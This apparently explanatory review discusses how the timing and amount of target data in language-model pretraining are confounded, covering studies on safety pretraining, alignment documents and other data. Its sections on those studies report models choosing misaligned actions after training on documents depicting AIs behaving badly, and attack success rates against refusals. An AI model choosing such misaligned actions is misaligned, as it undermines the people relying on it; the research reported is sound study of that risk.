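The *effect of amount* is the change in the result when the number of target tokens rises from 1.6 to 4 billion and the period stays the same. It is 12 percentage points (A − D) for data spread throughout training and 36 points (C − B) for late data. The *effect of timing at equal amount* is the change in the result when the same target tokens move from the whole run to the last 40%. It is −4 points (C − A) with 4 billion tokens and −28 points (B − D) with 1.6 billion.

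As with dose and day of pregnancy, the *interaction* is the difference between the two effects of amount. It is also the difference between the two effects of timing:

(C − B) − (A − D) = 36 − 12 = 24

(C − A) − (B − D) = −4 − (−28) = 24

In this example, a late start does a lot of harm when there is little target data but hardly any when there is plenty, so no single effect of timing describes all four results.

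The size and even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) shows this with figures on smoking, asbestos and lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers without asbestos exposure, and 0.67% and 4.50% with it. Measured as a difference, the interaction is positive, because smoking added 0.84 percentage points to the risk without asbestos and 3.83 points with it. Measured as a ratio, it is negative, because smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 without asbestos and by only 6.7 with it.

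If both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. Reporting an interaction between timing and amount therefore means little unless the researcher names the scale, preferably before seeing the results. Percentage points suit most questions about safety because they translate directly into the number of harmful answers per thousand requests. The scale matters less when an effect reverses direction. If late data raises the refusal rate at one amount and lowers it at another, the reversal appears in both percentage points and ratios.

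### Why "what fraction is due to timing?" has no single answer

The refusal rate is 40 points lower in run B than in run A, and how much of that gap is attributed to B's later start rather than its smaller amount of data depends on which change is made first. If the researcher changes the timing first (A to C), the rate falls by 4 points, and cutting the amount (C to B) lowers it by another 36, so timing accounts for 10% of the gap. If the researcher cuts the amount first (A to D), the rate falls by 12 points, and the later start (D to B) lowers it by another 28, so timing accounts for 70%.

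Both calculations are correct. They differ by the 24 points of interaction, which arise from the late start and the small amount together. Averaging them gives 40%, but this splits the interaction equally only by convention. Without an interaction, the fraction would be the same regardless of the order of the steps.

Demographers have the same problem when they divide a difference in deaths between two populations into parts due to population size, age structure and death rates. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* compares two existing methods. One counts every interaction involving population size as part of population size's effect, and the other counts none of them. Both methods also give different results depending on which population is the starting point.

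An older article on genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974), illustrates the underlying objection with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't show who contributed more.

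Lewontin also criticizes the common substitute of dividing the variation among results into percentages due to each factor. Those percentages depend on which conditions were sampled. A researcher who ran the example with 4 and 3.9 billion target tokens would probably credit nearly all the variation to timing, because the amounts hardly differed. Publishing the result of every run, along with the effect of timing at each amount, is more informative.

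### What the target data replaces

Every run in the example has the same total number of tokens, so more target data means less ordinary data. Run A has 96 billion ordinary tokens and run D has 98.4 billion. A − D is therefore the combined effect of adding 2.4 billion target tokens and removing 2.4 billion ordinary ones. The removal is called *displacement*. Displacing 2.4% of the ordinary data probably matters little for most behaviors, but displacing a larger share can matter a great deal.

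Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, handled displacement in two ways when they mixed computer code into the training text of 374-million-parameter models. In their *competitive* setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens and code replaces text, up to a share of 90%. In their *additive* setting, the text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top. For a code share of m, the total is then

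total = text / (1 − m)

so a model with 50% code trains on 264 billion tokens. The competitive setting keeps the length and cost of training equal, but a model that does badly on a language task may have suffered from the missing text and not from the code. The additive setting protects the text, but models with more code also train for longer.

Petty and colleagues therefore also prepared text-only datasets with the same total length as each additive mixture. This lets them compare a model trained on 132 billion tokens each of code and text with two text-only models, one trained on 132 billion tokens and the other on 264 billion. The first matches the mixed model's amount of text and the second matches its total amount of training, but no text-only model can match both.

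Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, took the additive approach to toxic text. They kept the amount of clean data constant and added posts from the forum 4chan, raising their share from 0% to 25%, so that a loss of clean data couldn't explain any harm. The total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Moderate amounts of toxic data improved the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Li and colleagues suggest that greater linguistic diversity may be the reason. But the models with more toxic data also trained for up to 28% longer, which could have raised their scores too.

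Adding target data on top of the ordinary data also complicates a timing experiment because it makes the run longer. If run A were run B plus another 2.4 billion target tokens, it would be 102.4 billion tokens long, and its learning-rate schedule would have to be longer too. Replacing ordinary data with target data is usually better, provided the researcher controls which ordinary data is replaced. Liu and colleagues compared each specialized mixture with a model that continued on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens, with all other training details identical.

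Runs with equal amounts of target data should also have the same replacement data, only in a different order. In the example, the researcher would select one set of 96 billion ordinary tokens for runs A and C, and add the same 2.4 billion tokens to that set for B and D. If the researcher sampled the ordinary text for A and C separately, one run might happen to get more text relevant to the behavior.

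Reordering doesn't remove every difference between runs, because moving 2.4 billion target tokens out of the first 60 billion moves 2.4 billion ordinary tokens in. This hardly matters when the ordinary data is one well-shuffled mixture, but it can matter when a developer saves the best ordinary data for the end. Run C then moves some of that data into an earlier stage, where it may have a different effect. The content of the replacement data also matters. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the models trained only on text rated as safe until the safety interventions began, so a later start also meant a longer period of safe-only text.

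### Repeats and new documents

A researcher with 4 billion unique target tokens can use each of them once in runs A and C, and use the same subset of 1.6 billion in both B and D. With only 1.6 billion unique tokens, runs A and C have to go through them two and a half times. The effect of amount is then an effect of repetition, which may well be smaller, since Chai and Xiong found that later passes lose much of their value. The repeats are also spaced differently, because one pass takes 40 billion tokens of training in run A and 16 billion in run C.

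Data also gets repeated when a researcher copies it to an earlier point in training without removing it from the later one. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) introduces a method called exposure therapy, which replaces some ordinary training updates with updates on examples from data that would otherwise appear mostly later. The examples also stay in the later data, so the model trains on them again. The method needs no extra data, but any benefit could come from the early exposure or from the repetition.

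Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, ran the experiment with and without this problem. In one version, they mixed between none and all of a specialized dataset into pretraining, then post-trained every model on the full dataset until its loss stopped improving. Models with more early exposure therefore saw more specialized data in total. The number of post-training passes could also differ, since each model stopped at a different point. Feng and colleagues point out that this version doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of total quantity.

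In the other version, each model saw the whole dataset exactly once, with a fraction λ of it in pretraining and the remaining 1 − λ in post-training. For instance, with 300 million target tokens and λ = 0.25, a model would see 75 million in pretraining and 225 million in post-training. The amount of target data, the unique tokens and the number of passes are the same for every model. Target data's share of the training mixture still changes, because it is a small part of pretraining and all of post-training.

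Avoiding repeated data can make runs less comparable. Liu and colleagues started each kind of specialized data late enough that the supply would last without repeats. Out of about 61,000 training steps, code began at step 6,000, math at 20,000 and instruction data at 40,000. At the shares they used, this comes to roughly 23 billion tokens of code, 10 billion of math and 2 billion of instruction data. They found that code greatly improved results on coding tasks and that instruction data helped very little. But the instruction data began much later than the code and was less than a tenth of the amount, so its content may not be the only reason it helped so little.

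### What to record for each run

Readers can check a comparison only if the researcher reports the details that the two constraints link. The table shows a minimal record for runs A and C, assuming 4 billion unique target tokens. The learning rates assume cosine decay to zero and ignore warm-up.

| Record | Run A | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Start and end of target data | 0 and 100 billion | 60 and 100 billion |
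| Share of target data | 4% | 10% |
| Amount of target data | 4 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens |
| Unique target tokens and passes | 4 billion, one pass | the same 4 billion, one pass |
| Number of target documents | count | same count |
| Average training still to come | 50 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Average learning rate on target data | 50% of peak | 12% of peak |
| Replacement data | 96 billion tokens | the same 96 billion, reordered |
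| Starting parameters and random seed | identifier | same identifier |
| Training between pretraining and each test | stages, data and length | same stages, data and length |
| Measure of behavior and scale | refusal rate, percentage points | refusal rate, percentage points |

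## Experiments that only change the start time

The most common timing experiment is the start-time experiment, the design used for runs A and B in the example above. It is easy to carry out because the researcher only has to switch from one data mixture to another at a chosen step. It also keeps the time of last exposure constant, because every model that gets target data is still getting it when pretraining ends.

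Safety researchers use this design to test how early safety training should begin. Sam and colleagues mention a precursor by Korbak and colleagues (2023), who used human preferences in pretraining small models. These models produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned on them after pretraining.

### Safety text from the start, from 20% or from 60%

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. The target data comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and includes harmful web text that a language model has rewritten to keep the facts and explain the danger, harmful requests paired with refusals, and moral education. It also includes harmful text with a special marker inserted at random, at about one position in twenty, so that the model learns to associate the marker with harmful content. Sam and colleagues tried both the full dataset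 and a reduced version without the markers.

The four models got 100%, 80%, 40% and 0% of the full package. The model that got none trained only on text rated as safe, so it shows what filtering out harmful text does without the package.

Sam and colleagues generated answers in two ways. Under standard sampling, the program picks each token at random from the ten most probable ones. Under SafeBeam, it develops ten candidate answers at once and discards the half in which the harmful-content marker is most likely to come next. SafeBeam therefore depends on how well the model has learned the marker. The main measure was the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts for which a model produced harmful text. The table shows which start time gave the lowest rate.

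| When tested | Standard sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on math problems | about 20% | 0% |
| Under deliberate attempts to defeat the refusals | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The best start time varied in these results. With SafeBeam, an early start was best on ordinary harmful requests, but a later start gave more protection against deliberate attacks. Under standard sampling, the best start was earlier after the models were fine-tuned on harmless grade-school math than before.

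The highest rates were around 35% after pretraining, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after the math problems. The instruction tuning included refusals, so every model then turned down nearly all the harmful requests, which left little room for the start time to make a difference. The math fine-tuning undid much of that protection, and the differences between start times reappeared. A researcher who had stopped after instruction tuning could easily have concluded that the start time hardly matters.

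Sam and colleagues also used harmless requests to check whether the models had become too cautious. An earlier start slightly reduced needless refusals under standard sampling but slightly increased them with SafeBeam, although the answers the models did give with SafeBeam were more helpful. Finally, they trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using only the models' internal activations. The classifiers worked best on models that had the package from the start, especially when it included the markers.

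### How the main finding changed

The abstract of the paper's first version, from January 2026, reports that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. The main finding in the second version, from February, is that starting between 20% and 60% often works best under standard sampling. The first version's results section already described this pattern, so the change is mostly in emphasis, but anyone who remembers only the first abstract will have the wrong idea of when to start.

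The second version also includes a table of general abilities, with seven benchmarks covering common sense, factual recall, science questions and math. A timing study needs this check because a model that writes incoherent text can look safe simply by producing few usable answers to harmful requests. The check doesn't rule out effects from the amount of target data, since two equally capable models can still differ in safety because one saw more refusals.

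A 2026 Manifund funding proposal, *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, cites the paper for the claim that the effects of safety data in pretraining are "sensitive to intervention timing". The effects may well depend on timing, but the paper's experiment can't establish that they do.

### The argument from non-monotonic effects

Sam and colleagues respond to this problem in the second version, saying that the effects are "not monotonic" in the number of intervention tokens, meaning that more tokens do not always make the model safer. Under standard sampling, the models with 80 or 40 units were safer than the one with 100. If only the amount mattered, and more were always better, the model with 100 units would be the safest, followed by those with 80, 40 and 0.

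The model with the full amount of safety text was not the safest, so "more safety text is always better" can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues instead suggest that timing matters, because a model may benefit from learning general, safe text before the safety interventions begin.

But an intermediate amount could also be best. Suppose the refusals in the package lower the attack success rate quickly at first and then hardly at all, while each unit of its marked harmful text teaches the model a little more about writing such text. In the invented figures below, the rate is 35% without the package, and timing has no effect.

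| Start | Units of target data | Reduction from refusals | Increase from harmful text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 25 points | 10 points | 20% |
| 20% | 80 | 25 points | 8 points | 18% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 points | 4 points | 17% |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35% |

The models that start at 20% and 60% come out safest, as they did in the real experiment, and this is entirely because of the amount of target data they see. A hump-shaped response to amount is plausible when the target data mixes material that could push behavior in different directions.

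The difficulty is built into the design, so no result could have avoided it. The formula for the amount when the share is constant, Q = p × (D − s), can be turned round to give

s = D − Q/p

Each start time goes with exactly one amount, so if a function h(s) describes how safe the models are for each start time s, then h(D − Q/p) describes the same results as a function of the amount Q alone. This works for a straight line, a hump or any other shape, and adding more start times only adds points to the same curve. To prefer one description, a reader needs information from outside the experiment, such as a reason to think that the response to amount has no hump.

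Measuring the response to amount directly can provide such a reason. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) keeps the stage of training fixed and varies the alignment data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens on three existing models. A response curve from this kind of experiment would show whether a hump is plausible for a given behavior, at least at that stage.

The other results of Sam and colleagues could also reflect either timing or quantity. SafeBeam relies on the marker, and the model that started at 0% had seen the most marked text, so that model's advantage might come from practice with the marker. The same applies to the classifier results. After the math fine-tuning, the best start time under standard sampling moved towards the beginning of training, perhaps because behavior learned early is harder to remove. It's equally possible that the effect of more safety text takes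 longer to wear away.

### The missing run

The experiment has no run like D that spreads the smaller amount over all of pretraining. To match the run that starts at 60%, such a run would have 40 units, with a share two-fifths as high as in the other runs.

If the new model were as safe as the one that started at 60%, the smaller amount would be enough to explain why the 60% model beat the one with the full package. If the new model did no better than the one with the full package, the late start would probably be the cause. A result in between would mean that both contribute. The lower share would remain a possible cause, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further by crossing timing with amount. But we would learn more from this one run than from several extra start times. It would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, or 32 GPUs for six or seven days.

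Repeating the existing runs would also help, because small gaps between start times could be due to chance in a single pretraining run. The shaded bands in the paper's charts show the standard deviation over five seeds, but they don't measure how much results would differ between models pretrained on the same schedule. For standard sampling, each result is an average over five samples, according to the appendix, so the band only shows how much one finished model's answers vary between draws. SafeBeam makes no random draws and has no band. A caption describes the classifier bands as covering five training runs, but the appendix indicates that Sam and colleagues trained the classifier, not the language model, five times on 1,000 examples.

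### Good and bad documents at three stages

Tice and colleagues also tested how late the target data can come. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with synthetic documents on three schedules: 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, 500 million in midtraining only, or 500 million in a short extra stage at the end. They ran each schedule twice, once with documents in which the AI behaves well and once with documents in which it behaves badly.

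The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action. Each scenario had two options, so random guessing would give 50%. The post-training figures differ from those given earlier because they were measured without any system prompt about good conduct.

| Documents present | Good documents, before post-training | Good documents, after | Bad documents, before post-training | Bad documents, after |
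|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra stage only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, both kinds of documents had the largest effect when they came last, with good documents lowering the rate and bad documents raising it. The amount can't easily explain this, since the models with the late documents had only an eleventh as many. A hump-shaped response to amount could explain all the results in the experiment by Sam and colleagues. It can't explain these results, because the midtraining and extra-stage models had the same amount but different rates, unless that difference is due to chance.

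The two models still differ in other ways. The documents made up a much larger share of the extra stage, so the model got through them in only about 240 gradient steps, compared with about 11,900 in midtraining. The extra stage also added a billion tokens to the total and ended just before the test. In both stages, the learning rate rose to the same peak of 0.000225 and fell along a cosine to zero, so the average rate on the target data was nearly equal. But the extra-stage model had already been through midtraining, so its learning rate rose from zero for a second time after pretraining. Any of these differences could have strengthened the effect, and the comparison doesn't show which one did.

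The first two schedules give a cleaner comparison in one respect. Both models got the same mixture of synthetic documents in midtraining, but one had also trained on 5 billion tokens of similar documents before that, so comparing them shows what the earlier documents add. Before post-training, the earlier documents weakened the effect. Misalignment was 9.2% rather than 6.0% with good documents, and 50.8% rather than 67.2% with bad ones. Tice and colleagues also tested the models every 2,000 steps during midtraining. The model trained on bad documents throughout pretraining became markedly less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps, although it was still getting bad documents at the same rate. They have no clear explanation for this.

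The same tests roughly indicate how much data the effect needs. Most models reached roughly their final rate early in midtraining, and 2,000 steps contain only about 84 million tokens of synthetic documents. If the response levels off that soon, the difference between 500 million and 5.5 billion tokens may matter little before post-training, though it could still influence how well the effect lasts.

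### Which advantage survives post-training

Post-training changed how the models ranked. The rate of misaligned choices rose by 4 percentage points for the model with good documents throughout, 18 for the midtraining-only model, and 14 for the extra-stage model. The model with good documents throughout then had the lowest rate, at 13.2%, followed by the extra-stage model at 15.2%. Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment data still works when it is added late and may not have to be there from the start.

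This is reasonable practical advice, since a developer with a finished model can get most of the benefit from 500 million tokens without pretraining again. The comparison is much weaker evidence about timing. The model with documents throughout may have kept more of its good behavior because it learned that behavior early, or because it had eleven times as many documents to learn from.

The 2-point gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is also small. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they only reflect differences among eight ways of presenting the questions. When Tice and colleagues repeated the experiment on ordinary data with most discussion of AI removed, the order reversed, with 15.6% for documents throughout and 11.9% for the extra stage. They tested both sets of models with four system prompts, and this was the only reversal in the eight comparisons. The model with documents throughout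 had the lowest rate in the other seven, twice by 0.2 points or less, and the midtraining-only model did worst in all eight. These results are more consistent than the headline figures suggest, but the eight comparisons aren't separate experiments because they come from only six trained models.

More surprisingly, the model that had the bad documents throughout chose the misaligned action 26.9% of the time after post-training, less often than the model that never had them. Adding 5 billion tokens of early documents to the midtraining ones lowered the final rate by 11 points when the documents were good and by almost 18 when they were bad. So the early documents can't have helped only by setting a good example. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to remove, consistent with work by Li, Chen and colleagues on toxic text.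 A simpler possibility is that a model that has seen more of these scenarios, good or bad, learns more from post-training about how to handle them. Either effect could come from when the documents appeared or from how many there were.

How far these results hold depends on the post-training, which here was about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. Most of its safety examples concerned misuse by people, not misconduct by an AI. Manifund's proposal cites a follow-up study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), as evidence that the effects of alignment data can fade in post-training. When Tice and colleagues continued training on harmless questions and code for another 728 million tokens, the rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, a single pass through a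 much smaller set of math problems brought out large differences. The two results don't conflict, since one group counted choices between two written options and the other counted harmful answers. But a claim that an effect "lasts through fine-tuning" needs to come with a description of the fine-tuning and the test.

Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per model at a cost of about $35,000. They list the single seed as a limitation, but point to other research in which training was fairly stable across seeds. The models trained on the documents throughout also received the ordinary data in a different order from the other models, so that part of the comparison isn't exact either.

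When the first results came out, a commenter asked for a simpler baseline in which the ordinary pretrained model is trained on the same number and kind of synthetic documents, then post-trained as before. The extra-stage model comes close to this baseline, but it was trained on 500 million tokens of documents, while the model it is compared with was trained on 5.5 billion. A late stage with all 5.5 billion tokens would make the amounts equal. Mixing the documents in equal parts with earlier data would make this stage 11 billion tokens long. It could start from an existing checkpoint, so it would add only about 2% to the compute used for pretraining and midtraining. The opposite control, which spreads 500 million tokens over the whole run at a share of about 0.09%, would require training a new model from scratch.

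## Moving or splitting a fixed amount of data

A start-time experiment can't separate timing from amount, because starting later also reduces the amount of target data. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in three ways. Some move a block of target data to different points in training, some divide a fixed quantity between an early and a late stage, and others repeat the data in the late stage until more repetition stops helping.

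### Moving one block

To move a block of target data, the researcher trains one model for each position, using the same target and ordinary data in every run. The amount, share and duration of the target data are equal across runs, so only the training before and after the block varies.

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick and colleagues moved a fixed block of computer-generated puzzles to different points in training. Each puzzle lists instructions to put symbols on a pile or take the top one off, and the model has to predict what is left. After "put A, put B, take one off, put C", the answer is C and A. The block contained 320,000 puzzles, with about 41 million tokens of instructions. They inserted it before a 135-million-parameter model had seen any language, or after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its 2.69 billion tokens of web text.

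They then fine-tuned each model on roughly 20,000 questions that require several facts in succession, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The F₁ score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

The puzzles had their own optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The language schedule paused during the puzzle block and then resumed. Otherwise, a late block would have had a much lower learning rate than an early one.

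The first position gave the largest gain, the three middle positions gave smaller ones, and the last position gave none on average. The table compares the first and last positions on three sets of questions. The learning rates are the peak values for most of the network's parameters while it trained on the puzzles.

| Puzzles | Learning rate | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
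| None | – | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before language | 0.004 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| After language | 0.004 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After language | 0.0013 | 36.0 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| After language | 0.0004 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

Averaged over the three sets, the initial block added 2.3 points. The final block subtracted 12 points at the same learning rate and 0.4 points at a tenth of that rate. By the end of language training, the learning rate had fallen to 0.0016, so a block at 0.004 made updates two and a half times as large as those just before it. The initial block came before the model had any language skills to damage. The same learning rate can therefore affect the model differently at different positions, and tuning the rate for each position would make the comparison fairer. The published tuning covers only the final position, so a lower rate might also have helped the blocks in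 the middle.

Forgetting can't explain why the initial block did best, because that block had the most training after it. But the length constraint leaves two explanations open. The model may be more receptive at the start, when its parameters are still random. Or the puzzles may only be useful if they are followed by a lot of language training, in which the model learns to apply the skill to text. The final block had only the fine-tuning questions after it.

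Shinnick and colleagues have some of the results they would need to tell these apart. They fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints, and the models with an initial block did better at every one. A quarter of the way through training, a model with an initial block has had as much language training since its puzzles as the 75% model has at the end. Comparing the two would hold that amount constant, although the earlier checkpoint would have had less language training overall.

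A much smaller model, with 12.7 million parameters, gave a similar result on an artificial task of following a chain of four links. Training on puzzles before language made the model learn the task faster, but training on them after language left it less accurate than a model trained without puzzles.

Shinnick and colleagues also tested whether more puzzles would help. They kept the initial block and added three more at 25%, 50% and 75%, quadrupling the number of puzzles. Compared with the initial block alone, scores rose on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but fell on MuSiQue, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the number of puzzles. However, the extra blocks also came later and may have disrupted the model's language skills, as the final block did. Making the initial block four times as long would be a better test of amount.

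The order is reversed for text that a model has to memorize. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into the training data of 1-billion-parameter models, some once and others up to 256 times. The insertions came to about 80 million tokens out of 100 billion. Four of the models received all the insertions within a single quarter of training, where they made up about 0.3% of the tokens in each case. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, and its checkpoints show that it could forget the texts once they stopped appearing. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than one that had them spread over the whole run.

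Both experiments hold the amount of data fixed, but their results conflict on whether early or late placement is better. This is probably because Wei and colleagues tested recall of particular texts, while in the puzzle experiment the model learned a skill that it later used on something else. It isn't obvious which of these a behavior like refusing harmful requests resembles, so neither result can safely be used to predict how timing affects it.

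### Moving single documents

A separate run for each position takes a lot of compute, so these experiments usually test only a handful of positions. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested thousands in one run by placing different documents at different points. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced 0.2% of the training chunks with chosen documents. The control was the institute's own run, which had the same data in the same order except for the replaced chunks.

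Each inserted document had a partner with a similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. Let L(d) be the average log-probability per token that a model gives to document d. The effect of inserting a document is then

[L_new(inserted) − L_control(inserted)] − [L_new(partner) − L_control(partner)]

averaged over all pairs. The second bracket turned out to be essential. Scientific papers that never went in still gained 0.042 in log-probability, because the new model had trained on thousands of similar papers. Insertion itself added only 0.023 for such papers. Without the partners, most of the apparent effect of seeing a paper would really have been an effect of seeing others like it.

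At the end of midtraining, it hardly mattered where a document had been. Over the first 90% of the run, moving a document 1,000 steps later raised its effect by only 0.0004. Someone who tested only the finished model could easily conclude that timing makes no difference, or that the model forgets nothing. But Banaei and colleagues also tested a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps had an effect of 0.084 when first measured and kept 21% of it to the end. Documents from after step 20,000 had an effect of only 0.022 but kept 82%:

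0.084 × 0.21 ≈ 0.018

0.022 × 0.82 ≈ 0.018

The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so early documents changed the model more, but their effects had longer to fade. Under a different learning-rate schedule, these two tendencies wouldn't cancel out, and the same experiment would show an advantage for early or late documents.

The effect didn't shrink steadily during post-training either. Its average size was 70% of the midtraining value after training on example conversations, 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 89% after reinforcement learning.

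### Splitting a fixed budget

Developers are more likely to consider moving some of their target data from post-training into pretraining than taking it out of post-training altogether. In the experiment where each model saw the target data exactly once, Feng and colleagues tested this by varying λ, the fraction of that data that went into pretraining rather than post-training.

Feng and colleagues pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens. The target data was 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of text about music, and λ was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After post-training, they fine-tuned every model on chemistry text to imitate a customer adapting the model to another purpose. They measured the loss on unseen music text before and after this fine-tuning.

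Before the chemistry training, loss was lowest when all the music text was in post-training, and it rose as more of the text was moved into pretraining. After the chemistry training, the pattern reversed, and loss was lower the more music text had been in pretraining. This reversal appeared at all three dataset sizes. A developer who tests models straight after post-training would therefore keep all the music text for that stage, while one who tests them after a customer's fine-tuning would move at least some of it into pretraining. Neither would be making a mistake, because **which timing looks better can depend on when the researcher measures**, even if the amount of target data is exactly equal.

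Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes, but the results they describe don't quite support this. If the loss after chemistry keeps falling as λ rises to 1, putting all the music in pretraining retains it best, and that is one of the extremes. An intermediate split is then best only for a developer who cares about both measurements.

Early and late data also differed in learning-rate schedule and in their share of the training mix. For the largest dataset, early data made up about 3% of the mix and late data made up all of it. An advantage for early data could therefore come from mixing it with ordinary text rather than from the stage at which it appears. It can't come from recency, because the post-training data was more recent when the chemistry training began.

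Feng and colleagues explain the better retention with a mathematical model, a network of two linear layers. The strength of each feature in this network is a product a × b, with one factor from each layer. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so a feature with both factors at zero stays at zero. Suppose a feature is useful only for music and has strength β in music text. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature's effective strength in the mixture is αβ, and the network learns it in pretraining if αβ is high enough. Otherwise, post-training can only improve the model on music by altering features that other text also uses, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes. A network that learned separate music features keeps them, because chemistry text never activates them.

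This account is plausible but depends on strong assumptions. The chemistry can't damage the music features because the two are assumed not to overlap. Post-training also can't create a feature from nothing in the model, though it probably can in a real language model. And the benefit depends on quantity as well as timing, since the early share has to exceed a threshold.

Feng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a public model, OLMo 2 7B, by fine-tuning it on chemistry and measuring how much it forgot of 50,000 post-training examples. The model forgot less of the familiar examples, meaning those it could already predict easily before post-training. Among examples it predicted equally well after post-training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory, but a text may be familiar because the model saw similar text early, because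 it saw a lot of similar text, or because the text is simple.

### Changing how concentrated the late data is

In the split by Feng and colleagues, the late stage is always pure target data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, varied this too. Their 150-million-parameter models trained on 4 billion tokens, with 4 million unique tokens of math, code or instruction-following examples as the target data. One setting, α, is the fraction of the target data that goes into the late stage. (It is the counterpart of 1 − λ.) The other, ρ, is the fraction of the late stage that is ordinary web text, which they call replay. If the model trains on Q target tokens in total, repeats included, the late stage has a length of

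αQ / (1 − ρ)

Suppose Q, the total amount of target data, is 100 million tokens, and half of it goes into the late stage. The late stage is 50 million tokens long if it contains no ordinary text, and 200 million if 75% of it is ordinary text. The amount of target data in the stage is the same in both cases, but its share falls from 100% to 25%.

Kotha and Liang report their results in a form that makes timing and amount easy to compare. They trained models on a reference schedule with different amounts of target data and fitted a curve of loss against amount. For any other schedule, they could then use the curve to find how much data the reference schedule would need to reach the same loss. The table shows how many times more target data a model would need if all of it came in the late stage, undiluted.

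| Target data | Best with all data late, mixed with ordinary text | Best with any split |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Math | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

With the best schedule, 4 million tokens of instruction data did as well as about 19 million would have done if placed at the end of training without any ordinary text. For code, all the improvement came from mixing in ordinary text, and moving some of the code earlier added nothing. The two changes partly substitute for each other, since adding ordinary text to the late stage no longer helped once three-quarters of the target data was in the early stage.

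These losses were measured at the end of training, with no further fine-tuning, yet using some of the data early helped for math and instructions. Feng and colleagues found that it hurt at the comparable point. The experiments differ in at least two ways that could explain this. Kotha and Liang repeated their target data, while Feng and colleagues used theirs once. Kotha and Liang also used a single learning-rate schedule for both stages, which Feng and colleagues did not. For math, lowering the learning rate only in the last 10% of training, instead of over the whole run, helped as much as having 28 times the target data, far more than any change in the split. Comparisons of splits under different learning-rate schedules may therefore mainly measure the effect of the schedules.

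### Letting the late stage use all it can

The third design lets the amount of target data differ between models. Some models get target data in pretraining and others don't, but all of them then train on it in a late stage until their loss on unseen target data stops improving. If the models that got target data only in the late stage are still worse, the shortfall can't be due to too few late passes.

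Feng and colleagues used this design in their other experiment with music text. Post-training could last up to 2 billion tokens, enough for nearly seven passes through the largest dataset and 67 through the smallest. All the models ended post-training with almost the same loss on music, regardless of how much they had seen in pretraining. After training on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had a lower loss on it, a benefit that was not clear right after post-training.

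They then repeated the comparison with many training settings. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one for both music and instruction data. At 1 billion parameters, it improved the trade-off for music and for one set of instruction data, but made no noticeable difference for another set.

The early-exposure models saw at most one extra pass of music, a small difference in amount if post-training went through the data several times. The difference was much larger in an earlier experiment that Feng and colleagues cite. The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and used 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs as target data. The target data made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of pretraining, and 5% comes to 10 billion tokens, or 33 passes through the data. They then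 fine-tuned every model on the target data alone, stopped when the loss on unseen text began to rise, and tried several learning rates so that the late-only models would do as well as possible.

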